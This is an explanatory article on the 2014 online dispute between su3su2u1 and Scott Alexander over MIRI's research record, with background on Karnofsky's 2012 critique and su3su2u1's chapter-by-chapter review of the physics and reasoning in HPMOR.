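# su3su2u1, Scott Alexander and the dispute over MIRI's research record

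## MIRI, its critic and its defenders in 2014

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of very capable artificial intelligence. In October 2014, su3su2u1, a pseudonymous Tumblr blogger, argued that MIRI had produced little research and that almost no academics cited it. Scott Alexander, who worked in psychiatry and wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, defended MIRI, as did two other people, one of them on its staff. su3su2u1 also wrote a chapter-by-chapter review of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a fan novel by MIRI's best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and was later accused of campaigning through several accounts.

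Most of the Tumblr exchange survives through *Tumblr on MIRI*, a Slate Star Codex post of 7 October 2014 in which Alexander quoted some passages and summarised the rest. The two sides argued about how an outsider should judge a research group when hardly anyone else works on its problem, and whether people who want to do good with their money should donate to such a group.

### The Singularity Institute

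Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute (SIAI or SI in documents of the time). He at first assumed that a machine more intelligent than people would also be more moral. He came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what it called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals stay safe for people as it grows more capable.

The case for hurrying went roughly like this. Within decades someone may build a machine far more intelligent than any person. It would pursue whatever goals it had, and nobody would be able to stop it. Most possible goals leave out nearly everything people value, so the machine would probably end humanity unless someone had worked out beforehand how to specify good ones.

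People still disagree about how far MIRI meant to build a Friendly AI itself. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, an essay written more than a decade later, criticises a plan from around 2013 for MIRI to build a world-altering Friendly AI. One commenter, who had spent about ten years around MIRI's researchers, remembered a more modest plan to make technical progress, start a wider field, and help the people who would make the big decisions think more clearly.

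From about 2006 to 2012, most of the institute's effort went into finding people who would care about its work. It ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and taught courses in clear reasoning. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays that drew many of the early readers to the site LessWrong and so to what people now call the rationalist community. Some projects were less related to the institute's main work. Staff told Karnofsky (2011) that a colleague, Michael Vassar, was working on an idea for a panel of experts who would make sense of the academic literature on subjects like nutrition.

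### Karnofsky's assessment of 2012

Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. Readers kept asking GiveWell about the institute. GiveWell (2010) had already told them on its blog that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky (2012) explained his objections in full on 11 May 2012, when he posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it.

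Some of Karnofsky's objections concerned the theory. He wrote that even if the institute built what it believed to be a Friendly AI, and a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the argument for its safety, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90%. The proof could contain a mistake or rest on a bad definition of safety, or the machine could have a flawed picture of the world. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and this one would have to work the first time.

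Karnofsky also thought the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool" and contrasted with an "agent". Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then displays the answer and the reasons for it, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, acts as a tool when it scores many routes and shows the user the best one. Practically all existing software can run as a tool, so he expected that very capable AI could too. People could then use the tool to study how to make an agent safe, and whatever theory of Friendliness the institute had worked out earlier would probably be of no use.

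His last theoretical objection was that the institute's scenario depended on too many specific things happening, in particular a sudden jump to general intelligence. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up looking meaningless or irrelevant.

Karnofsky's criticisms of the organisation were the ones that mattered most to su3su2u1 two years later. Karnofsky found its endorsements unimpressive. Supporters said its staff were unusually rational, but he could see no achievements to back that up. Publications per person seemed low, and the core staff seemed busier with LessWrong posts and rationality training than with Friendly AI. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. He concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's own mission than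 donating, though he liked what he had seen of its new leadership and said what might change his mind.

GiveWell endorsed the decision not to recommend MIRI, but the arguments were Karnofsky's own, and his colleagues had not necessarily reviewed them. su3su2u1 blurred this distinction a little in 2014 by writing that, as far as they knew, GiveWell's position was that MIRI was "not an effective institute".

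The institute had hired its new leader, Luke Muehlhauser, as a research fellow in September 2011 and then made him executive director. After reading Karnofsky's draft, he conceded that its complaints were either right, especially about past competence, or wrong in ways that the institute had never clearly explained. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote in the same thread, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this".

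They conceded much less on the theory. Yudkowsky allowed that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent, but said that the mathematics for a tool was not much easier to get right, even if a tool sounded much safer in English. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. He explained the thin research record by saying that a proper Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem, and that the institute had spent its time building a movement that might provide both. He cited as evidence of progress the Summit, the Sequences and HPMOR, which he said had been surprisingly good at catching the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists.

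Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough. He also pointed out a drawback of this defence. An institute with one narrow task can promise specific results, and donors can check whether it delivers them. If the task is to reduce the risks of AI by whatever means, including building a community, donors have much less to check and need far more confidence in the people.

Under Alexander's 2014 post, a commenter called Gavin gave a reason to discount GiveWell's verdict: GiveWell could never have endorsed a charity that most people would put on a level with conspiracy theories, because it would have lost its own credibility. Alexander replied that if GiveWell had secretly liked MIRI, it could simply have avoided criticising it. That seems right, since GiveWell didn't need to publish such a long critique to protect its reputation. Karnofsky also kept talking to the people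 he had criticised, and MIRI recorded strategy discussions with him in October 2013 and January 2014.

### The change of April 2013

By then the institute had been renamed MIRI. In April 2013 it announced that it would stop running rationality training and the Summit and do only research (MIRI, 2013). The Center for Applied Rationality, a separate organisation, took over the training, and Singularity University acquired the Summit. MIRI would also put less effort into public outreach, because it was not sure that more outreach would achieve much and because groups at Oxford and Cambridge, which had more prestige, were taking it up.

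MIRI also changed the kind of research it did. It had mostly written explanations of the problem and studies of strategy, such as how AI might develop and what could usefully be done about it at the time, but it now put mathematics first. One example it gave was the "Löbian obstacle". A program that rewrites its own code should make sure that the new version will reason soundly. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent formal system of the usual kind can prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. A program that relies on such proofs therefore has trouble verifying that a successor which reasons the same way is sound.

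MIRI gave practical reasons for choosing mathematics. Very few people could do good strategic work, so it was hard to buy, whereas a mathematician could take up a clearly stated problem without caring about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on one draft result within hours of its appearing on MIRI's blog. MIRI chose mathematics partly because academics would notice it, so su3su2u1's later demand for signs of academic notice is harder to dismiss as an outsider's fixation.

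MIRI planned small workshops at about $5,000 each and did not promise to hire anyone. The first, in November 2012, had brought together four people and led to a new probabilistic logic. In *2013 in Review*, MIRI counted roughly as much public Friendly AI research in that year as in all earlier years combined, by Yudkowsky's idea of what counts. This is good evidence that the change was real, but it also shows that little such research existed before 2013.

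*Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), published four months before the dispute, said that MIRI would continue to do less outreach and more research, and set a "stretch" goal of raising $1.7 million that year. (Alexander put the annual budget at about $1 million.) The workshops had helped MIRI recruit two new researchers, though newcomers found it hard to contribute much at them. AI researchers were beginning to ask what they and their students could work on, but MIRI was still only planning an overview of its technical agenda. The mathematical programme was about eighteen months old when su3su2u1 began to count papers. su3su2u1 also quoted Karnofsky on staff who spent their time on rationality training, but that description predated MIRI's shift to research.

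### The exchange on Tumblr

su3su2u1 took their name from SU(3)×SU(2)×U(1), the symmetry group of the standard model of particle physics. They said they had a PhD in physics, had left the field after graduate school and now worked in machine learning, though all of this rests on their own word. They had read some of the institute's technical documents when it was still called SIAI and were unimpressed.

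Alexander opened his post by disclosing that he had done odd jobs for MIRI "once or twice several years ago" and had no current connection with it. Two people joined in on his side, and he gave no surname for either. "Robby" worked at MIRI, while Alexander said nothing more about "Tarn". Yudkowsky later commented under the post.

Alexander was therefore both a party to the argument and its main record-keeper. He was fair in quoting su3su2u1 at length, marking his own insertions with square brackets and letting the critic have the last word. He mostly paraphrased the defenders, after admitting that the conversation had become confusing, and left out one strand of it, which he described as "Dueling Anecdotal Evidence".

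Alexander seems to have misread su3su2u1 in at least one place. The critic had written that the active researchers "appear to be a few (non-CS, non-math) grad students". In the passage as Alexander quotes it, the previous sentence is about the Future of Life Institute, a separate organisation at MIT, and this one most naturally reads as being about the institute too. Alexander took it as a description of MIRI's staff and replied with a list of their degrees and competition prizes. Where the Slate Star Codex post includes both su3su2u1's words and Alexander's summary of them, the quoted words are more reliable.

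The dispute began with a remark about effective altruism, the movement that tries to find and fund the charities that do the most good per dollar. After seeing people discuss it on Tumblr, su3su2u1 wrote that their biggest problem with it was that most of the self-described effective altruists they knew gave money to MIRI. They granted that this might reflect their acquaintances more than the movement. Judging by the past decade's output, they wrote, "MIRI is primarily a fanfic and blog-post producing organization", and giving to it seemed to them like spending money on personal entertainment.

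Alexander called part of this a mean-spirited potshot. He said that MIRI did not produce fan fiction and that what its employees wrote in their own time was nobody else's business, though he thought MIRI might once have given Yudkowsky a couple of weeks off to work on HPMOR as outreach. This dismissal was too quick, because Muehlhauser had named HPMOR among the institute's successes when he answered Karnofsky in 2012, so a critic could reasonably count it as part of what donors were getting. su3su2u1 later admitted that the original remark had been snarky and said they had meant that MIRI's fan fiction and blog posts were far more plentiful, and better received, than its research.

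Judging MIRI by effective altruism's criteria also set a high standard. A commenter called Thecommexokid pointed out that an effective altruist asks whether a charity deserves support more than any other, not just whether it deserves support. Another, Auroch, thought this too strict, since GiveWell itself advised donors to split their money among several top choices, and said being in contention for the top should be enough. Thecommexokid was not persuaded that MIRI met the standard, but donated to it anyway for other reasons and did not call it effective altruism.

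## The argument over endorsements, papers and citations

Alexander answered the remark about fan fiction with three things he thought MIRI had done well. The first was publicity. He wrote that the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines quickly become far more intelligent than people, had gone in about ten years from crackpottery to something public intellectuals took seriously. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had given MIRI's cause friendly attention, and *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that drew partly on MIRI's ideas, was a best-seller. The second was MIRI's list of publications and the seven research workshops it had held. The third was its support inside technology companies. Shane Legg, whose early work had been funded by a MIRI grant, had helped persuade Google to set up an AI ethics board.

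Alexander admitted that giving MIRI credit for all this took "a certain level of faith", since Legg and others might have pushed for the same board anyway. But in the comments under the Slate Star Codex post, he said he knew for a fact that MIRI had got two of its largest donors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, interested in the risks of AI. Tallinn had then played a big part in starting similar institutes at Cambridge and MIT.

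su3su2u1 accepted most of the facts about publicity but thought they proved little. Popular books and famous admirers were "more advertising", and few of the admirers had published anything in computer science or pure mathematics. Investors were no better as a guide. BlackLight Power had raised nearly $100 million over two decades, with big names in energy production behind it, although in su3su2u1's account the man running it was a crackpot who thought he could make energy by burning water.

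The comparison supports only the narrow point that an idea can attract money and famous supporters even when specialists know it is wrong. Physicists could check BlackLight's claims against well-tested theory. Nobody had refuted MIRI's claims in that way, and su3su2u1 didn't say that anyone had. Alexander agreed that wrong ideas could attract such support, but replied that people inside the field were willing to vouch for MIRI.

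### Advisers and staff

His best examples were Russell and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Their widely used AI textbook has three pages on the possibility that success in AI could end the human race, and cites a paper by Yudkowsky. Russell was due to attend MIRI's next workshop. MIRI also had four research advisers, all with doctorates in computer science or physics.

su3su2u1 replied that none of these people did research for MIRI. They had been to conferences with Nobel laureates themselves, but had never "worked with them" in the academic sense of writing a paper together. If Russell wanted to help, the best thing he could do was publish a good technical result with Yudkowsky in a good journal.

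The textbook citation should have counted for something by su3su2u1's own standard, since Russell and Norvig are two of the best-known people in AI and a great many students read their book. But they were citing a warning, which is different from building on a technical result.

Alexander also defended MIRI's staff. He counted fourteen people with "research" in their titles, including one with a doctorate in computer science, two with doctorates in mathematics and two more working towards one. He thought this was pretty good for an organisation that competed with Google for people and offered half the pay. su3su2u1 answered that outsiders could not tell what these people contributed if they published little while at MIRI and did not cite MIRI in their work elsewhere. su3su2u1 also did not think talented students were hard to recruit, having recently hired four from a top computer science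 programme for a few days in exchange for pizza and beer.

### Whether outreach was the job

MIRI's defenders mainly explained its thin research record by saying that it had been doing other work. Its 2008 website listed its work as "research, education, and outreach", and it had turned to mathematics only in 2013. Alexander compared it to Al Gore's campaign on global warming, arguing that nobody would dismiss the popularity of *An Inconvenient Truth* as self-promotion, because Gore was trying to get people to pay attention.

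su3su2u1 called this a reframing of the past. They remembered talks from well before 2013 in which the institute described Friendly AI research as its primary purpose and said it was uniquely placed to do it. They did allow that Muehlhauser seemed to have noticed that the house was out of order and might succeed in fixing it. But they thought it a bad idea to fund an organisation with a poor record because it looked as though it might be changing.

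Yudkowsky then sided with the critic on this point in the comments. "Outreach is not what MIRI ever thought its primary job was," he wrote. He said the job had always been to solve the technical problem, and that MIRI could not have written up its progress earlier because there had not been enough of it. Alexander, confused, asked whether Yudkowsky was saying that MIRI had tried for more than ten years and made no technical progress, which would mean agreeing with its strongest critics. Yudkowsky replied that of course there had been progress. He wrote that creating a field from nothing takes a lot of work before anyone can publish a research agenda full of crisp results, and that until then people have to explain things in person at a whiteboard.

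That may be true, but an outsider can't distinguish it from a decade without progress. It also weakens the defence that Alexander, Robby and Tarn had been making. MIRI did spend years on outreach, but if its leading researcher thought all along that the technical problem was the real job, su3su2u1 was entitled to ask how that job was going.

### Counting the papers

su3su2u1 went through the publications on MIRI's website and counted 6 peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in its whole existence. Most students who finish a physics PhD, they wrote, publish that many papers individually in about half the time.

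The count roughly matches MIRI's current publication list, which has 8 journal articles, 16 conference or workshop papers and 7 book chapters from before the dispute. Later additions or different criteria for inclusion could easily explain the difference. One of the articles had come out the month before in *Communications of the ACM*, which MIRI described as the most-read peer-reviewed publication in computer science.

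su3su2u1's division between reviewed papers and conference presentations was too sharp, however. Notes published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, mention that one of MIRI's 2014 conference papers had gone through peer review.

Other details of the list support su3su2u1's criticism. None of the eight journal articles is a mathematics paper; they cover subjects such as predictions about AI, brain uploading and selecting embryos for intelligence. Half of them have a co-author from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and su3su2u1 had complained that most of MIRI's citations circulated in an "echo chamber" between the two organisations. Of the 22 entries for 2013, the year MIRI turned to mathematics, 18 first appeared as drafts, notes, working papers or technical reports.

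The comparison with physics students is harder to assess. A student who matches MIRI's output in half the time is twice as productive as the whole institute. If MIRI had four researchers on average, the student is eight times as productive as each of them. With five, the student is ten times as productive, which matches the "order of magnitude" in Alexander's paraphrase. These headcounts are guesses, since nobody in the exchange gave a figure for the whole period.

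But the comparison changes a lot with the years chosen. Nineteen papers and presentations over the fourteen years from 2000 come to about 1.4 a year, or 0.34 for each of four researchers. A student who produced all nineteen in seven years would average 2.7 a year. MIRI's list has nothing in an outside publication before 2007, though, and the 31 items from then until October 2014 come to about four a year, or one per researcher. That cuts the gap from eightfold to less than threefold. MIRI's researchers still come out behind the student, even though this calculation ignores seven empty years, includes book chapters and gives MIRI full credit for papers written with outsiders.

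Mathematicians also generally publish less often than physicists, and a physics student usually joins a group whose supervisor already knows which problems are likely to produce a paper. A similar comparison had once misled su3su2u1. In a post kept in the *su3su2u1 physics tumblr archive*, they described finding that an insurer's most junior claims handlers beat the senior ones on nearly every measure, and then realising that the juniors were getting all the easy cases. The physics student is a bit like those juniors, so the eightfold figure should not be taken literally.

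### Why so little reached journals

Alexander first answered that no journal existed for MIRI's older research on what would happen in an intelligence explosion, so MIRI published the parts that touched other fields and kept the rest on its website. Nor did it bother him that a small circle of people cited one another. Three or four research teams wrote most of the papers on a psychiatric screening questionnaire he was studying at the time. He conceded that this excuse did not apply to mathematics, and that if MIRI was trying to produce real mathematical results, it ought to be sharing them with other mathematicians.

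Robby, speaking from inside MIRI, said that it was short of people, that its two recent recruits still needed training, and that Yudkowsky was very slow at formal writing. He said MIRI would have loved a full-time science writer to turn its researchers' results into publishable papers. He meant this to reassure readers, but it alarmed several academics among them. Ilya Shpitser, a computer scientist, objected that producing a clear write-up of a mathematical result is part of the research, and that someone who can't explain a result has probably not fully understood it.

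Alyssa Vance, whom Alexander associated with the older New York rationalist group, took a more combative line. Her argument is available here only in Alexander's summary, and he was not sure he had done it justice. In that summary, she argued that academics are judged on papers and citations, so they work to produce them, and the numbers stop tracking real progress. (This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it.) She argued that MIRI, whose donors did not demand papers, could ignore these incentives and get on with the work. She thought anyone still unconvinced was probably using the lack of citations as an excuse.

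The complaint about academia is reasonable, and academics make it themselves. *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform* (Trueblood et al., 2025) discusses how to reform a system that often gives credit for prestigious publications and citation counts. The complaint is less convincing as a defence of MIRI. Ken Arromdee, a commenter, pointed out that grading an essay by its number of sentences would be stupid, but that a one-sentence answer to a question asking for the origins of the French Revolution in detail still deserves a low grade.

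Alexander sympathised with Vance because his own study, which should have taken two hours, had turned into weeks of ethics forms and negotiations over co-authors. Sniffnoy, a commenter with some experience of mathematical research, replied that mathematicians avoid most of this. For them the hard part is writing and cleaning up the proof, and after that they are most of the way to submitting it. Colleagues expect them at least to post it on arXiv, the public archive where mathematicians and physicists share papers. MIRI's list has only three arXiv papers from before the dispute.

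### What happens when a proof is written out

The researchers in the comments agreed with su3su2u1 only in part. Shpitser called it silly to measure output by the number of papers, because doing so encourages people to slice their work into the smallest pieces a journal will accept. Jadagul, a research mathematician, thought formal publication important but not critical. Both insisted on a full written proof. Jadagul said that "a surprising and sad number of proofs disintegrate" between the sketch and the finished document, and Shpitser would not call something a proof until someone had written it up.

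Douglas Knight disagreed. He had never seen a capable person's result fail while they were writing it up, and thought most errors were found when outsiders tried to understand the work. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came up as a test case. Wiles announced it in lectures in June 1993, a colleague's questions about the manuscript exposed a gap, and the repair took about a year and a half. The example partly supports both Knight and Jadagul, since an outsider helped find the mistake but needed a manuscript to do so. On either account, a result that stays on a whiteboard or in a rough draft misses the checks that catch errors.

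Jadagul added that MIRI should be held to a higher standard than other mathematicians, because its whole case for proving theorems was that nobody could safely trust a design for Friendly AI just because it seemed right. It was odd, Jadagul argued, to then ask people to trust proofs for roughly the same reason.

Yudkowsky answered that MIRI already had plenty of technical papers online, and that journals had no reviewers who knew enough about MIRI's subject to spot a mistake. He wrote that once Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute had posted an idea on LessWrong and alerted MIRI and perhaps half a dozen others, "his actual work of peer review is done". This might find errors quickly, but the reviewers would be a handful of people who already shared Armstrong's assumptions, and su3su2u1 had complained that hardly anyone else was looking at the work.

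### What citations can measure

su3su2u1 thought the defenders had missed the point. They were not arguing that papers bring citations, that citations bring prestige and that prestige gets researchers' attention. Their argument was that the goal of outreach is to get AI researchers to focus on MIRI's ideas, and that citations measure directly whether this has happened. Endorsements and popular books are only means to that goal, so, they asked, "why should I measure the means when I can directly measure the ends?"

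This is a much better argument than the one about the number of papers. It avoids most of Vance's objection, since citations could be useful evidence even if MIRI did not chase them. But nobody in the exchange, as Alexander recorded it, gave a citation total for MIRI. su3su2u1 said their own most-cited physics paper had more citations than all of MIRI's peer-reviewed papers combined, but readers could not check this without knowing who su3su2u1 was.

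A citation total would not have settled the matter either because, as another commenter, Viliam Búr, pointed out, it depends on the size of the field. If one researcher in ten finds a paper useful enough to cite, it will get a hundred citations in a field of a thousand people and two in a field of twenty. MIRI's forecasts about AI belonged to a small field. Russell had no reason to cite them in a technical paper on machine learning, however highly he thought of them.

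Low citations are better evidence of neglect when many people already work on the question, can easily find the paper and have had time to respond. MIRI's work in logic and decision theory came closest to meeting these conditions because it touched on established subjects, but much of it was less than two years old and available only as drafts on MIRI's site. The low count could mean that logicians had read the work and were unimpressed, or that they had never seen it. su3su2u1 fairly blamed MIRI for the second possibility as well, because MIRI was hardly trying to publish.

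Citations are also a less direct measure of influence than su3su2u1 suggested. Earlier in the exchange they had proposed looking at whom researchers cite and "what they work on", but they dropped the second criterion from the final version. A researcher might hear MIRI's argument at a conference and change subject three years later without citing MIRI in between. MIRI credited its outreach and Russell's conversations at conferences for the interest AI researchers were starting to show in 2014. If that was right, some outreach was working before citations could reflect it.

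A citation count also cannot show whether a result is true. su3su2u1 thought that MIRI's work on Löb's theorem was interesting and that its main result looked right, even while complaining that it was not getting citations. Whether a result is useful is harder to judge without looking at citations. su3su2u1 held that the ultimate test of a paper's importance was whether people were using its ideas. Jared Harris, another commenter, observed that AI researchers mostly use what helps them get results within about eighteen months, which would count against almost any work on machines that nobody can build yet. This explains why a useful result might go uncited, but it gives a donor no reason to think that MIRI's results were useful.

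### Alexander's two models

Alexander ended by drawing the disagreement as two flowcharts. In the optimistic one, MIRI has won public interest and may well have made unpublished mathematical progress. Papers and citations would help it make more progress, but it is in good shape without them. In the pessimistic one, papers and citations are the only way to turn tentative results into robust ones, and then to win researchers' support and reach a good outcome. On that view, MIRI has laid some groundwork but failed to follow it up.

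The models differ mainly on whether MIRI needs to publish. The mathematicians' comments support the pessimistic model on this point, at least on the need for written proofs, because apparent progress may not hold up when someone tries to write it out.

Alexander thought that even donors who accepted the pessimistic model could reach opposite conclusions. They might decide that MIRI was hopelessly incompetent and deserved less support, or that it was a group of inexperienced amateurs who deserved more support, along with some prodding, because nobody else was willing to try something difficult and necessary. He saw little in the exchange that "changes my opinion of the organization one way or the other". He also passed on Robby's point that people who worried about AI but doubted MIRI could give to the Future of Humanity Institute, which had plenty of papers and citations.

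## The review of HPMOR and the questions about its author

In HPMOR, Harry Potter's aunt has married an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives at the wizarding school Hogwarts well versed in science and determined to work out how magic works. Yudkowsky used the story to teach much of what he had written about in the Sequences: how to test a hypothesis, how people's judgement goes wrong, and how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. The story has 122 chapters and more than half a million words. *Review of Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2015) called it one of the best-known pieces of fan fiction, read even by people who despise the genre. The author's notes reproduced in Fanlore's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* pointed readers to a guide to learning everything Harry knows, and to job openings at "a related nonprofit".

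su3su2u1, in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, gave the novel 1.5 stars out of 5. The archive puts this verdict first, followed by entries on the individual chapters, often written over a glass of scotch. None of it has dates, and it isn't clear when su3su2u1 began. They mention Thanksgiving, presumably in 2014, shortly before the entry on chapter 78, and Mardi Gras, which fell on 17 February 2015, at chapter 90. The overall review mentions Terry Pratchett's death on 12 March and covers the ending, which Yudkowsky published on 14 March, so it can't be earlier than that. The chapter 2 entry, which has the most to do with MIRI, could come from before or after the October argument.

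su3su2u1 did find things to like. They praised the brisk action scenes and some clever reworkings of the original plot, and thought that a reader who looked up every scientific reference would learn a lot. They also liked a mock battle in which Hermione beats Harry because she plans with her team while he relies on himself.

su3su2u1's main complaint was that a reader who did not look things up would learn dozens of false things. They also thought Harry was a poor model of a scientist. He decides, for example, that a magical drink must predict when something funny will happen and make people drink it just beforehand, but he doesn't test the idea. He dismisses a supposed gateway to the afterlife as a fraud without going to look at it. su3su2u1 called this Aristotelian science, in which Harry looks at something, thinks hard and knows the answer. There are exceptions, and they acknowledged one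 in chapter 22. Harry varies the words and gestures of spells, has Hermione cast them without knowing which are genuine, and finds that his theory was wrong.

The last big complaint was that Harry suffers very little from his failures. When a teacher locks his Time-Turner, a device for travelling back a few hours, Harry finds another student who will use one for him. He goes heavily into debt to save Hermione from prison, but the debt soon disappears. When Hermione dies, the villain brings her back to life.

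### Conservation of energy

In chapter 2, Professor McGonagall levitates Harry's father and then turns into a cat. Harry takes the levitation calmly, but protests that the cat violates conservation of energy, which follows from "the form of the quantum Hamiltonian". He adds, "Rejecting it destroys unitarity and then you get FTL signalling!" (FTL means faster than light.)

The Hamiltonian, H, is the mathematical object that represents a quantum system's energy and determines how its state changes. Unitarity means, roughly, that the probabilities of all possible results of a measurement still add up to one as the state changes. Harry is therefore claiming that conservation of energy is built into the laws of physics, that unitarity fails without it, and that signals can then travel faster than light.

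Harry's first claim, that conservation of energy is not just an arbitrary rule, is right. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved that symmetries in the laws of physics produce conserved quantities. Energy is conserved if the laws are the same tomorrow as today. dxu, a LessWrong commenter, infers that nobody who understands the theorem can coherently imagine a universe exactly like ours except that energy isn't conserved. Something deeper would have to change too.

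The second claim is wrong, as su3su2u1 said. Take a particle with two possible states, whose energies are +E and −E, and suppose that a magnetic field sets the size of E. The particle has an 80% chance of being in the upper state and a 20% chance of being in the lower one, so its average energy is 0.8E − 0.2E = 0.6E. Now somebody slowly doubles the field without changing its direction. The equation of motion is

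iħ d|ψ⟩/dt = H(t)|ψ⟩

Here |ψ⟩ is the state and ħ is a constant. H(t) changes only the phases of the two parts of the state, so their probabilities stay at 80% and 20% and still add up to one, but the average energy has doubled to 1.2E. In general, the total probability stays fixed, while the average energy changes at the rate ⟨∂H/∂t⟩, the average rate at which the Hamiltonian is changing.

In a laboratory, the extra energy comes from whatever changes the field, so the total energy of the particle and the equipment stays the same. If the laws of nature themselves changed with time, nothing would have to supply the energy, but the evolution could still be unitary.

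Harry's third claim is better than su3su2u1 allowed, because losing unitarity can make faster-than-light signalling possible. su3su2u1 wrote that none of this had much to do with such signalling. Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart and share a pair of entangled particles, which will both give 0 or both give 1 when measured, with even odds. Normally nothing Alice does to her particle can change Bob's odds. But suppose she has a non-unitary device that doubles the amplitude for 0. Probability depends on the square of the amplitude, so the odds of 0 against 1 become four to one. Once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, Bob's chance of seeing 0 has risen from 50% to 80%. With enough pairs, Alice could send him a message instantly.

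Some theories in which quantum states collapse at random give up unitarity without allowing faster-than-light signalling. But in 1990 Nicolas Gisin showed that a nonlinear version of quantum mechanics proposed by Steven Weinberg would allow it. Harry's mistake is to claim that rejecting conservation of energy destroys unitarity. His next step, from the loss of unitarity to signalling, is defensible if "you get" means "you may get".

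su3su2u1 also mocked Harry for worrying about the cat when the levitation had already broken conservation of energy. But the amounts are very different. Lifting an 80 kg man by a metre takes about 800 joules, which a hidden source of power could easily supply. If a 60 kg woman becomes a 4 kg cat, 56 kg of mass has gone missing. By E = mc², that is about 5 × 10¹⁸ joules, or the energy of some 1,200 megatons of TNT. Harry had good reason to find the cat more alarming.

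su3su2u1's own way of explaining the problem was much clearer than Harry's. They asked readers to imagine an elephant and a man in two carts hanging over a pulley. The elephant goes down and pulls the man up. At the bottom the elephant turns into a man, at the top the man turns into an elephant, and everything is back where it started. If the elephant has mass M, the man has mass m and the drop is h, each cycle releases

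(M − m)gh

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a 5,000 kg elephant, an 80 kg man and a drop of 10 metres, this is 4,920 × 9.8 × 10, or about 482,000 joules, enough to heat nearly a litre and a half of water from room temperature to boiling. One cycle a minute would give about 8 kilowatts for ever. (This assumes that the transformations cost nothing. If turning into an elephant took more energy at the top than the reverse change gave back at the bottom, the gain could disappear.) A reader who had never heard of a Hamiltonian could follow this, which supports su3su2u1's complaint about Harry's jargon.

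### Genetics and game theory

In chapter 23, Harry and his classmate Draco Malfoy investigate whether marriages with non-magical people are making wizards weaker. Harry proposes that magic depends on a single recessive gene. Under this hypothesis, wizards have two magical copies, and Squibs, the non-magical children of wizards, have one, so about a quarter of the children of two Squibs should be wizards. Draco finds 6 wizards among 28 children of Squib couples, close to the expected 7, and they conclude that magic is not being diluted.

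su3su2u1 pointed out that two wizards would have only magical copies to pass on, so on Harry's theory they could never have a Squib. This is right if a Squib has two wizard parents, as su3su2u1 assumed. If one wizard parent is enough, the theory can survive, because the other parent could supply a non-magical copy.

su3su2u1 also objected that, however Squibs are defined, one gene might switch magic on while several others determine how strong it is. The one-in-four ratio would then appear even if strength was being diluted, so Draco couldn't use his figures to answer his original question. The boys also hadn't checked whether wizards were getting weaker at all. su3su2u1 was right on both points, although they said their biology was limited to a few half-forgotten college courses and asked readers to correct them.

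The game theory in chapter 33 is closer to MIRI's subjects. Harry and Draco each lead an army, both are losing to Hermione, and Harry treats the decision to team up as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. As su3su2u1 described the contest, if both boys cooperate, each has a chance of first or second place, while a boy who betrays a loyal partner is sure to come second. Betrayal therefore pays only if the other boy will also betray.

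Under those rules, su3su2u1 was right that this is not a prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call it a stag hunt. The difficulty is trust, since neither player has a reason to betray a partner he expects to cooperate. But su3su2u1 also made a mistake in explaining the original problem. They said a prisoner whose partner betrays him gets a long sentence whatever he does, which would leave him no reason to prefer betrayal in that case. In the standard version, betraying his partner too shortens his sentence.

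su3su2u1 was sometimes unfair about how often Yudkowsky got things wrong. In chapter 14, Harry says that ordinary matter going backwards in time looks like antimatter, and that a kilogram of antimatter meeting a kilogram of matter would explode with the force of 43 million tons of TNT. su3su2u1 called this correct physics, and the arithmetic works too. But about twenty chapters later they wrote that they thought all the science so far had been wrong.

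su3su2u1 did correct some of their own mistakes. They had doubted that a Time-Turner would help much with hard computing problems until another blogger explained how it could. Harry's future self hands him an answer, he spends up to six hours checking it, and then he goes back and hands it to his earlier self. This works for any problem whose answer he can check in that time, however long it would take to find. su3su2u1 added the correction to the entry and left the original mistake there.

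### From the novel to MIRI

After discussing the physics in the chapter 2 entry, su3su2u1 turned to the people praising the novel in its comments, and wished they could gently talk some of these people "out of a poor financial decision". They wrote that donating to MIRI would not help save the world, because the institute was horribly unproductive and most of the money would pay for blog posts and fan fiction. They supported this with the same comparison to a physics student that they used in the argument with Alexander.

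su3su2u1 returned to the subject at chapter 109, where the villain describes a few neglected Atlanteans who tried to build a device that could save their civilisation. The reviewer took this as Yudkowsky's flattering portrait of his own work on Friendly AI, and again called MIRI one of the least productive research organisations in existence.

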